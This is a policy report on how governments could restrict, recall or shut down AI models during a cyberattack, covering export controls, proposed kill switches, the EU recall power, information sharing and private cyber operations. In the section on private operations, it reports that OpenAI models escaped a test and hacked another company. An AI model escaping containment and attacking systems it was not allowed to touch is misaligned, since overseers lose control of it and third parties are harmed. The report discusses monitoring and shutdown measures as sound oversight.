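Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the ban as chaotic and explains that Fable 5 was the public version of another model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans, probably because customers' account and payment details don't prove their nationality. A developer that cannot reliably tell which customers are foreign has to cut off everyone or risk breaking the law.

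OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did not want such vetting to become normal practice but thought it was the best way to get wider access approved. Anthropic's two models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

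The episode is the best evidence so far that a government can get a hosted model switched off quickly. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because the government was worried about what the model might do and no publicly known attack was under way. Officials did not have to trace an attacker, choose between several models or keep hospitals' software running.

### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send controlled technology abroad. Under the department's rules, giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation, and deliberately ignoring the requirement is a crime.

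Using a hosted model is less clearly an export. When a customer in London asks Claude a question, the customer receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In guidance dating back to 2009, the Commerce Department treated the remote use of computing power as a service that export rules generally did not cover. The government could argue that some answers contain controlled technology, such as certain hacking tools. That argument is fairly strong when a user asks the model to write an exploit but weak when a user asks it to summarise a meeting, and a ban on foreigners using the model covers both.

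A company would find it hard to test this in court. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so the company would probably have to argue that the department had exceeded its authority under the act or violated the Constitution. The June restrictions also ended before most lawsuits would have reached a final ruling.

Export controls would be poorly suited to the opening scenario if the attackers were American, because the law gives the Commerce Department no basis for stopping five citizens in Ohio from using an American model. The June ban affected Americans only because Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving the Ohio group.

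Export controls are also a poor way to remove an open-weight model, because they generally do not apply to software that anyone can already download. When the Biden administration placed the weights of the most powerful models under export controls in January 2025, it exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later. An order to take a model off an American website might also violate the First Amendment. Several federal courts have treated encryption source code as protected speech, but courts have not settled whether a model's numerical parameters are speech too.

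### Is this a licensing system?

The executive order does not create a licensing system, because it neither requires companies to get permission before they act nor penalises those that go ahead without it. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system by executive order alone. It would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new act of Congress. Without either, the courts would have stopped it.

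Critics look instead at how the government behaved after the order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of its author's argument, made when Trump signed the order, that the "voluntary" programme was really compulsory preapproval. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reach a similar conclusion. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October by the legal site Lawfare, also treats the arrangement as licensing in practice.

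The critics are mostly right. Just Security's argument applies to the executive order, but export control law still gave the government authority to act. A developer that skips the voluntary review now knows that the Commerce Department may bar foreign customers from using its model the day after launch. Few companies would take that risk with a model that cost billions of dollars to build.

The US arrangement still lacks several features of an ordinary licence, such as public criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release details. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in individual companies without clear rules.

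Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because the government acts arbitrarily and after the release. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, though not in this way. The company and the administration had been fighting for months over limits on the military's use of Claude, so some critics suspected that safety was not the only motive. Published criteria for restricting models would make that suspicion easier to confirm or dismiss.

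They would also help in an emergency. If a developer knows which findings could lead to a restriction, it can build the necessary controls beforehand, such as a way to accept hacking requests only from approved customers. In June, the only restriction Anthropic had ready was apparently to withdraw the models altogether.

### Could the Defense Production Act compel a developer?

The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a developer help with the response than to making it restrict or shut down a model. The government could place a contract with the developer for urgent work, such as searching its records for the attackers' accounts, and use the act to put that contract ahead of other customers' orders. It could get hospitals' security teams access to the model in the same way.

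For a shutdown, officials would have to rely on a different clause, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. They might use it to reserve a developer's computing power for defenders, which would leave less for everyone else. But to control general sales to civilians under the act, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. A model that criminals are misusing isn't scarce. After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, a judge would probably hesitate to find a shutdown power in a law about shortages.

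Past use of the act on AI developers does not settle whether it can be used to take a model off the market, because the government was instead trying to get something from the developers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the act's information-gathering power to require developers to report on their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order when he returned to office. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use, but declared the company a supply chain risk instead. The relevant powers will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends them.

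### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering three proposals that would give the Commerce Department a clearer power to block dangerous models. None of them is law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

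*The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, compares the three. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials might be able to block a model without first telling its developer what the model had to achieve. That flexibility would be useful in an emergency, but it could repeat the main problem with the June withdrawal. Schiff's bill gives officials the most control before release, when nobody outside the company has a copy of the model. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months.

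All three proposals focus on dangerous models. During an attack, the government might be worried about one customer of a model that millions of people use safely. An emergency law should therefore let officials order narrower measures, such as banning that customer or preserving the records, before they consider suspending the model.

### Britain's "kill switch" debate

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued in 2025 that British ministers needed emergency powers for AI incidents. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed such a power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs supported it, including two Conservatives, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants stricter regulation of AI, worked with Sobel on the text.

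UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers write regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, which includes large-scale disruption to essential services.

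The opening scenario could meet these conditions because the amendment covers AI systems whether or not they act autonomously. The minister would not need proof, and could act before the intruders revealed themselves if investigators had already found them. But at noon on Monday, there may be no reasonable grounds to believe that AI played any part.

Data centres would have to prepare for an order by installing the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown, setting up secure communications with the minister and holding regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could not resume operations until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days, and companies could ask the High Court for relief, including compensation.

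These duties may be the best part of the amendment. A cloud company that has practised isolating one customer's machines can probably stop an attack without shutting down the whole data centre. The amendment would be even more useful if it listed narrower measures like this and required ministers to consider them first.

The Commons did not add the amendment to the bill. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) contains a wider version, which two members of the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, then proposed. It would place duties on AI companies as well as data centres, with up to two years in prison for ignoring them. But as drafted, the offence covers failures to prepare and does not clearly cover disobeying the shutdown order. The power over AI systems would also cover only those available to many people or to essential services.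 If the attackers were running a stolen model that nobody else used, the minister would have to close the data centre.

Kidron also proposed "red lines" under which some AI services would need approval from the AI Security Institute before anyone could offer them in Britain. Developers would have to show that these services could not do certain things, such as substantially accelerate a sophisticated attack on critical infrastructure. The institute's tests in 2026 suggest that the best models can already do this when their safeguards are off. If the rule applied to what a model can do without safeguards, it would probably keep frontier models out of Britain.

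### Why ministers resisted, and what they proposed instead

On 4 September UK ministers were still exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). A week later the government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models there would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought a British switch would do little against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

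Supporters also had a narrower use in mind. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said in a post quoted by Computer Weekly that the power would help when attackers were using data centres in Britain. The Cabinet Office's objection does not answer this point, because a country can have a good reason to stop an attack from its own territory even if the attackers might move abroad. But the government was right that the amendment would do nothing about attackers using a data centre in Virginia. Sobel acknowledged in PoliticsHome that the switch had limits and that superintelligence was a deeper problem.

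The bill would also let ministers give directions to infrastructure operators, but these would affect AI models mostly indirectly. A minister could order a power company to stop using a particular model, but the attackers could keep using it. Before giving the model's developer an order, the minister would have to bring the developer under the bill. Kidron proposed adding AI products to one of the bill's definitions partly to find out whether it covered chatbots.

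On 12 October the government announced that it would explore stronger legal protections. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) covers reporting near misses and preparing for incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the incidents governments usually plan for. A week later the government proposed its own clause. According to Telecompaper, the clause is meant to help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and detailed regulations and consultation will follow.

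The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to run tests, wherever the companies are based. Ministers could penalise a company that refused. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a foreign developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre used its model, even an open-weight one.

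Inspection and testing could show ministers how attackers got round a model's safeguards, and help them stop the next group from doing the same. They are much less useful for stopping an attack that has already begun. Smith also criticised the government for introducing the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left perhaps one day to debate it. The complaint is fair, because the power could affect almost any large AI company.

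### The EU's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply with such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

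The process usually starts with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It can demand documents from the developer and, if those are not enough, test the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a serious risk. Before requesting a measure, the office can discuss safeguards with the developer. If the developer of one of the most powerful models promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and leave the model on the market.

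The Commission's powers under the act work better for a lasting fault than for an attack in progress. If tests found that a model's safeguards failed whenever users wrote in Latvian, the Commission could require the developer to fix the problem and restrict the model if it refused. The act has no separate emergency procedure for these models, so a European government would do better to contact the developer directly on the first day of an attack.

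The Commission's power applies to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU, and to the most powerful open-weight models as well as hosted ones. But its orders concern the European market. If the five attackers were in Brazil, they could still attack a hospital in Germany with a model that the Commission had withdrawn in Europe. A large fine might persuade the developer to restrict the model everywhere, but the act does not require that.

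### What defenders would lose

Defenders use the same models as attackers. According to the Cabinet Office, two British government pilot projects used frontier models to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Researchers also found one of October's PHP flaws with OpenAI's tools. If a government withdrew a model during an attack, a hospital's security firm could lose its best means of finding the intruder, and the attackers might already have switched to another model.

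Italy provides some evidence of how much a shutdown disrupts users' work. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Those first two days are also when an emergency order would do the most damage to defenders, although writing software is different from defending a hospital, and people rely on AI much more in 2026.

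The government could avoid much of this by limiting a model to approved users. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic had earlier given selected technology companies a preview of Claude Mythos under Project Glasswing. For this to work in an emergency, officials need a list of approved users before the attack, and it must include the firms that hospitals and small water companies use. They would also have to watch for stolen accounts, since one approved user's password could let the attackers back in.

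### Models in other countries

The US government can give orders to most of the leading Western developers because they are American companies. A British minister can only put pressure on them through their business in Britain, or ask the US government to act. Blocking a foreign service does not work well either. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose during Italy's suspension of ChatGPT. People capable of breaking into a power company would have little trouble getting past a block that ordinary internet users can avoid.

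China's regulators can order companies there to suspend a generative AI service, but they might not do so at the request of a government they consider hostile. RANE warned that American restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign customers. If that happened, the US government would have less influence over the models that future attackers used.

American control can hurt allies too. Four days after the ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah cited it in the Commons as a reason to worry about dependence on foreign technology (UK Parliament). Her committee later made a similar point about scientists (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*). In the Lords, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute proposed that Britain build its own model (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*). *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’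 with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports calls for British companies to rely less on foreign suppliers.

A British model would give British defenders something to use if the United States cut them off, but it would not stop attackers from using an American one. An agreement between the two governments would be cheaper and more useful during an attack. Britain could send evidence against particular accounts to the United States, which could promise to pass it to the developer within an hour. The agreement could also protect allied hospitals and security agencies from losing access when the United States restricts a model.

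### Copies that survive a recall

Governments have the least control over weights that have already left the developer. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, a language model it had not released to the public. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded the files and begun adapting them. In January 2025 Italy ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over privacy concerns. The order restricted the hosted service, but anyone could still download the weights from other websites.

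Removing the main download can still help a little by making the model harder for people with limited skills to find. A warning can also persuade hospitals and cloud companies to stop running a dangerous version. Neither measure helps much against a group that saved a copy weeks before the attack.

Cloud companies could look for known models on rented machines, but attackers can alter or encrypt the model files. Searching every customer's machines would also expose much private data. A more realistic order would require a cloud company to shut down particular machines after investigators had traced malicious traffic to them. If the attackers were using their own computers, the police would have to find and seize them. Victims such as hospitals and power companies would still have to remove the intruders from their networks, even if the model were shut down.

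## What can governments achieve only with the companies' help?

The company that runs a network mostly has to remove intruders itself, and officials often need its advice to write a sensible order. The US energy secretary can tell a utility to isolate an infected control centre, but only the utility's engineers know whether its substations can run without that centre for a few hours. AI companies are also likely to be the first to notice misuse of their models, as Anthropic was with the espionage campaign of 2025. When attackers exploit a flaw in a commercial product, people with access to its source code have to fix it, and a government order might make them start sooner but cannot ensure that the fix works.

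Asking a company for help is also usually quicker than ordering it to help. Before giving an order, officials have to check that the law's conditions are met and find the right company to send it to. A call to an engineer they already know takes a few minutes, and the engineer may mention something they hadn't thought to ask about, such as a second suspicious account.

### What companies can do on the first day

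In the opening scenario, four kinds of company could act on Monday before any order reached them.

| Company | What it can do within hours | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Ban or slow down suspicious accounts, save their records, look for similar requests, warn other developers | Times, internet addresses or malware from the victims, to match against its records |
| Cloud provider | Turn off machines the attackers rent, keep copies of their disks, lend victims clean servers | The addresses the attack is coming from |
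| Software maker | Confirm the flaw, publish a temporary workaround, write and test a fix | A sample of the exploit |
| Infrastructure operator | Close remote connections, change administrators' passwords, switch to manual control, save logs | Details of what other victims have found |

A developer will often be unsure whether a customer is an attacker or a hospital's security contractor. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists several measures short of a ban, including stricter blocking, lower usage limits, repeat identity checks and a move to a less capable service. A lower limit would hurt a group running hundreds of copies of a model much more than a contractor running one.

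The developer may also want to give investigators the attackers' conversations with the model. US law generally stops communications companies from handing over customers' messages without a warrant or similar order, with an exception for emergencies that endanger life. That exception would probably cover an attack on hospitals but not the theft of a bank's customer list. It is unsettled whether these rules cover chatbot conversations, so a cautious company might wait for a warrant.

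### The channels

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to share information and plan with security firms, cloud providers and other large technology companies. In January 2025 the collaborative published a playbook for incidents involving AI, with checklists of what companies should share. Taking part is voluntary, and CISA cannot use the forum to make members answer questions.

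Most infrastructure operators deal more often with an information sharing and analysis centre, usually a non-profit body that serves one industry. A bank that finds a malicious address can send it to the financial centre, which can remove the bank's name and warn the other members. The centres for electricity and health care work similarly. Each specialises in its own industry, so on Monday the power companies' centre and the hospitals' centre would still have to compare what they had received.

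Smaller organisations may miss the warnings. The centre for state and local governments lost its federal funding in September 2025 and began charging for membership, which is hardest on the towns and small water systems that have no security staff.

AI developers have a similar arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and flaws. OpenAI wants members to share information faster. It also wants a government-led, real-time hub where AI companies and cloud providers could exchange warnings and put urgent protections in place. Such a hub could stop the five attackers from moving to a second developer an hour after the first banned them. It would also need to include the victims' sharing centres, because otherwise the developers would not know which addresses to look for.

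### A sharing law that keeps expiring

Company lawyers have reasons to be wary of these channels. A customer might sue over the disclosure, a regulator might use it as evidence of poor security, or a journalist might obtain it through a freedom of information request. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. It limits companies' liability, exempts what they share from freedom of information requests and preserves their legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy. It also restricts regulators' use of the information. The utilities' association APPA says the law also gives some protection from antitrust claims and covers publicly owned power companies.

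The protection covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as a malware sample or a description of how the attackers got in. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. The law does not require anyone to share information or act on a warning.

The law will expire at the end of 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the law (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The Trump administration also wants a multi-year renewal. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee until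 the new Congress and insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported fears at the time that the government was receiving less information. Denis Calderone, a security executive, said some organisations stopped sharing completely until the law's protections returned (Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Neither source gives a count, so it is unclear how much information went unshared. If an attack came during another lapse, a hospital's engineers might have to wait for its lawyers' approval before warning anyone. Congress could prevent this by making the protections continue automatically during a significant cyber incident.

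### When competitors need to act together

Companies can share a malware sample more easily than they can agree on who gets help, because antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, even with a good motive. Examples would be the three largest cloud companies agreeing to reserve their spare servers for hospitals and turn other new customers away for a week, or the leading AI developers agreeing to switch off the same hacking abilities on the same day. The 2015 law lets competitors help one another against a cyber threat, but it does not permit them to divide up a market, organise a boycott or exchange customer lists.

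The Defense Production Act offers a way around this. Under section 708, the government can bring competitors together to write a voluntary agreement after finding that conditions may directly threaten national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must conclude that no arrangement that restricts competition less would achieve the same purpose, and the government publishes the agreement. A company sued under antitrust law can then defend itself by showing that it was carrying out the agreement. Section 708 is one of the few parts of the act that do not expire.

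The process is slow, however. FEMA began developing an agreement with medical suppliers in May 2020, two months after the COVID-19 emergency began, and the agreement took effect in August. An agreement between cloud companies would therefore help during a sudden attack only if they had signed it months before. It could set out which victims get servers first and who can activate it. Officials could use it for any large attack, whether or not the attack involved AI.

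### What the companies have promised

The best-known promises are in the White House Accord, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented it as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

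The accord got its first firm deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also lists board reviews among the January deadlines. These measures might prevent some misuse, and an auditor could check whether a company keeps the records that investigators would need. But none of the deadlines concerns what a company should do during an attack.

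Other programmes give defenders access to powerful models. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos to selected organisations before it was willing to release the model widely. Fortune (2026) said the group included big technology companies and banks, and reported in June that Anthropic had added another 150 organisations. OpenAI criticised confining such models to a few approved partners, arguing that attackers would not wait. Its own Trusted Access programme has several tiers, with stricter vetting for more capable or permissive models.

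A small group of users is easier to monitor, but it leaves out most hospitals and water systems. A larger group has more passwords to steal, and one stolen account could give attackers a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. OpenAI's plan to reach small operators through security firms seems sensible, because many operators could not run the model themselves and one vetted firm can protect hundreds of clients.

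OpenAI later committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support through Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a programme for essential services. A related American programme includes a pilot with the sharing centre for state and local governments, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*. Axios also reports that many operators lack people who understand the physical equipment they are protecting. A model might find a flaw in a pump controller in minutes, but someone still has to know whether installing the fix will stop the pump.

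In August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, with other organisations' support. It calls on every organisation to treat cyber defence almost as an emergency already under way, and on security firms to help infrastructure operators install and check fixes. It asks governments to fund essential services that lack staff, and AI companies to provide access, money and training. This division of work is reasonable, but the letter sets no amounts or dates. It also recommends wider use of a product that OpenAI sells. The advice may still be right, but OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence that the tools help.

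| Commitment | What is binding |
|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing; it is voluntary |
| Project Glasswing | The terms of use that each partner accepts |
| OpenAI's Daybreak programmes | Contracts with particular customers, but not the $1 billion total |
| August 2026 open letter | Nothing |

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company might face legal consequences for falsely claiming to have hired an auditor, but probably not for hiring one late.

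### The PHP emergency of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, and no single company controls it. In October 2026, security researchers who had used OpenAI and Google models to audit its code reported two critical flaws to its developers, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Normally the researchers would then keep the flaws secret until a fix was ready.

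This time, word got out before PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October. Even a rumour is useful to attackers, because they learn from it which program to search, and with AI they can search it quickly. Rather than wait for the fixes, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget describes in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

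Releasing a fix puts anyone who has not installed it at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. CISA issued its two-day order to federal agencies on 27 October, six days after the fixes came out.

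Almost everything that protected the public in that first week was therefore voluntary. Researchers reported the flaws, developers fixed them, and website owners closed their sites or installed the update. Luck may have contributed to the outcome, and an intruder can stay hidden for months, so that week does not prove that the system works.

The BBC could restrict its website for a few hours without endangering anyone. A hospital that relied on PHP for its appointment system would have had a harder choice, and might have had nobody on duty who could make it. A sharing centre can help most in cases like the hospital's, by telling its members which systems they can safely disconnect and which they should protect in another way until the fix is ready.

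### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

PHP's developers could fix its flaws with an update, but a weakness in encryption is much harder to repair because the same mathematics protects millions of different products. Encryption keeps card payments private and lets a computer check that an update comes from the software's maker. Someone who could defeat that check could send a power company malware disguised as a routine update.

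In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately on unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before they told the public, and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic (2026)). They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. In their joint statement, they mention no legal duty to report.

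The public first heard about the findings on Wednesday 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use. The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, in *Feds*). Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the faster move.

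Nobody said which encryption methods were affected. Anthropic had added to the confusion two days earlier by publishing separate research on a theoretical attack against the mathematics behind the new standards. Bitcoin fell sharply, and shares in security companies rose. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. On Saturday the two developers and the administration issued coordinated statements to calm people. "The world is not ending," an official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

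The case for withholding the methods is strong because publishing them now would give attackers years to use them. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what is wrong, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to replace the affected encryption in their own systems. The federal government's existing deadlines for its most important systems are 2030 and 2031.

Withholding the names of the affected methods is harder to defend. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people without solid information will rush their upgrades and cause outages. The public had to guess which methods were affected. The head of Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised people to assume that the two most common kinds of web encryption were affected, while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. Naming the methods would have told rival governments where to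 look, but the NSA's guidance had already listed several methods to remove. A hospital with old equipment and a small budget needs the names to decide which machines to replace first.

Soghoian also distrusts the NSA's role because the agency both breaks and protects codes, and might already have known about the weaknesses. He would rather have NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak for the government and brief independent cryptographers. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. That is some evidence that the NSA didn't already know, though the British agency is part of GCHQ.

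Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on code-breaking at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October. They also said the agency was considering security clearances for such work and a "first look" at important findings, although Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements (The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If the sources are right, the government got three companies to pause a line of research without publishing an order that anyone could challenge.

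### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

The US government might find it easier to work with AI companies if one agency were responsible for them. The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. In August 2026 the non-profit group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding it, with CISA as the lead agency. The new sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centres and specialised chips (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

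Designation would give the companies easier access to federal threat intelligence, security software and help with incidents, often for free. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told Johnson that CISA suits the role because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that span them. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects agencies to fight over the role, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI security under President Trump. He also noted that the existing sectors for information technology and communications could cover frontier models.

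Designating AI companies as critical infrastructure would not let CISA order a developer to do anything. When the government designated election systems in 2017, states got more federal help and a new centre for sharing threat information, but they kept control of their elections. For AI companies, the main benefit would be a known contact and regular practice working with the other sectors. It would be odd, though, to give free federal services to some of the world's richest companies while towns pay for their threat warnings. CISA could start by naming a contact for each developer, which it can do without a designation.

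### Private companies in government cyber operations

So far the companies' role has been defensive. A private company that breaks into an attacker's computer without permission commits a crime, even if the attacker struck first, and the 2015 law does not protect measures that damage other people's systems. In August 2026 a presidential memorandum created an exception, a programme in which approved companies can spy on foreign cybercriminal groups and disrupt their systems under federal control (Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*).

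The memorandum defines a target broadly, as any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans or American interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or works wholly under its direction. If the intelligence agencies cannot clearly show a link to a government, officials are to assume there isn't one. The memorandum rules out operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to an armed attack under international law.

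If the five people in the scenario were abroad, a company in the programme might be able to shut down the servers they use to control their malware. But investigators would first have to find the right servers. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the machine sending commands to an American hospital might belong to a clinic in Poland. The presumption about government links is also risky, because it permits action when the evidence is weakest, and a state secretly backing the group might treat the operation as an attack on itself.

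The memorandum does not exclude operations run by AI agents. Just Security's article recommends testing such agents on realistic practice networks, monitoring them while they work, keeping logs that nobody can alter and ensuring an operator can shut them down. It also recommends a narrower set of targets. These seem like minimum conditions after OpenAI's models escaped a test in July and hacked another company.

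### When interests diverge

Voluntary help is least reliable when it would hurt the company most. A developer might hesitate to withdraw a profitable model on thin evidence, a software maker might play down an embarrassing flaw, and a payment company might delay admitting a breach until it knows how customers will react. Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers of Auburn University's McCrary Institute credit American developers with openness and restraint, but argue that the country cannot rely on voluntary restraint alone (Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*). They add that the next dangerous model might come from a Chinese company that sees no need to warn the US government.

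The events of 2026 are weak evidence that companies will cooperate against their own interests, because the government had leverage over them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the voluntary review of a new model before its release, "we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). By then the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Altman has also said the government is right to decide how companies handle research on code-breaking. A smaller company, or one based abroad, might have less to fear from refusing.

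An unwilling company can do only what an order literally says, so replacing every request with an order would not solve the problem. Governments would do better to require only the few things that officials can describe exactly and that a company has little excuse to refuse, such as saving records, closing accounts that investigators have identified and passing on warnings. Diagnosis and repair depend much more on skill and goodwill, so it makes more sense for governments to pay for that work and protect the companies that help.

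Cilluffo and Sellers propose a duty of this kind, under which AI providers would have to preserve evidence, report serious incidents quickly and warn one another, so that an attacker banned from one service could not simply move to another. The providers would need legal protection for those warnings, because a mistaken warning could cut off an innocent security firm during an emergency. The firm would also need a quick way to appeal, ideally to a person who could restore its access within the hour.

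## How does responding to an attack differ from rescuing a company in financial trouble?

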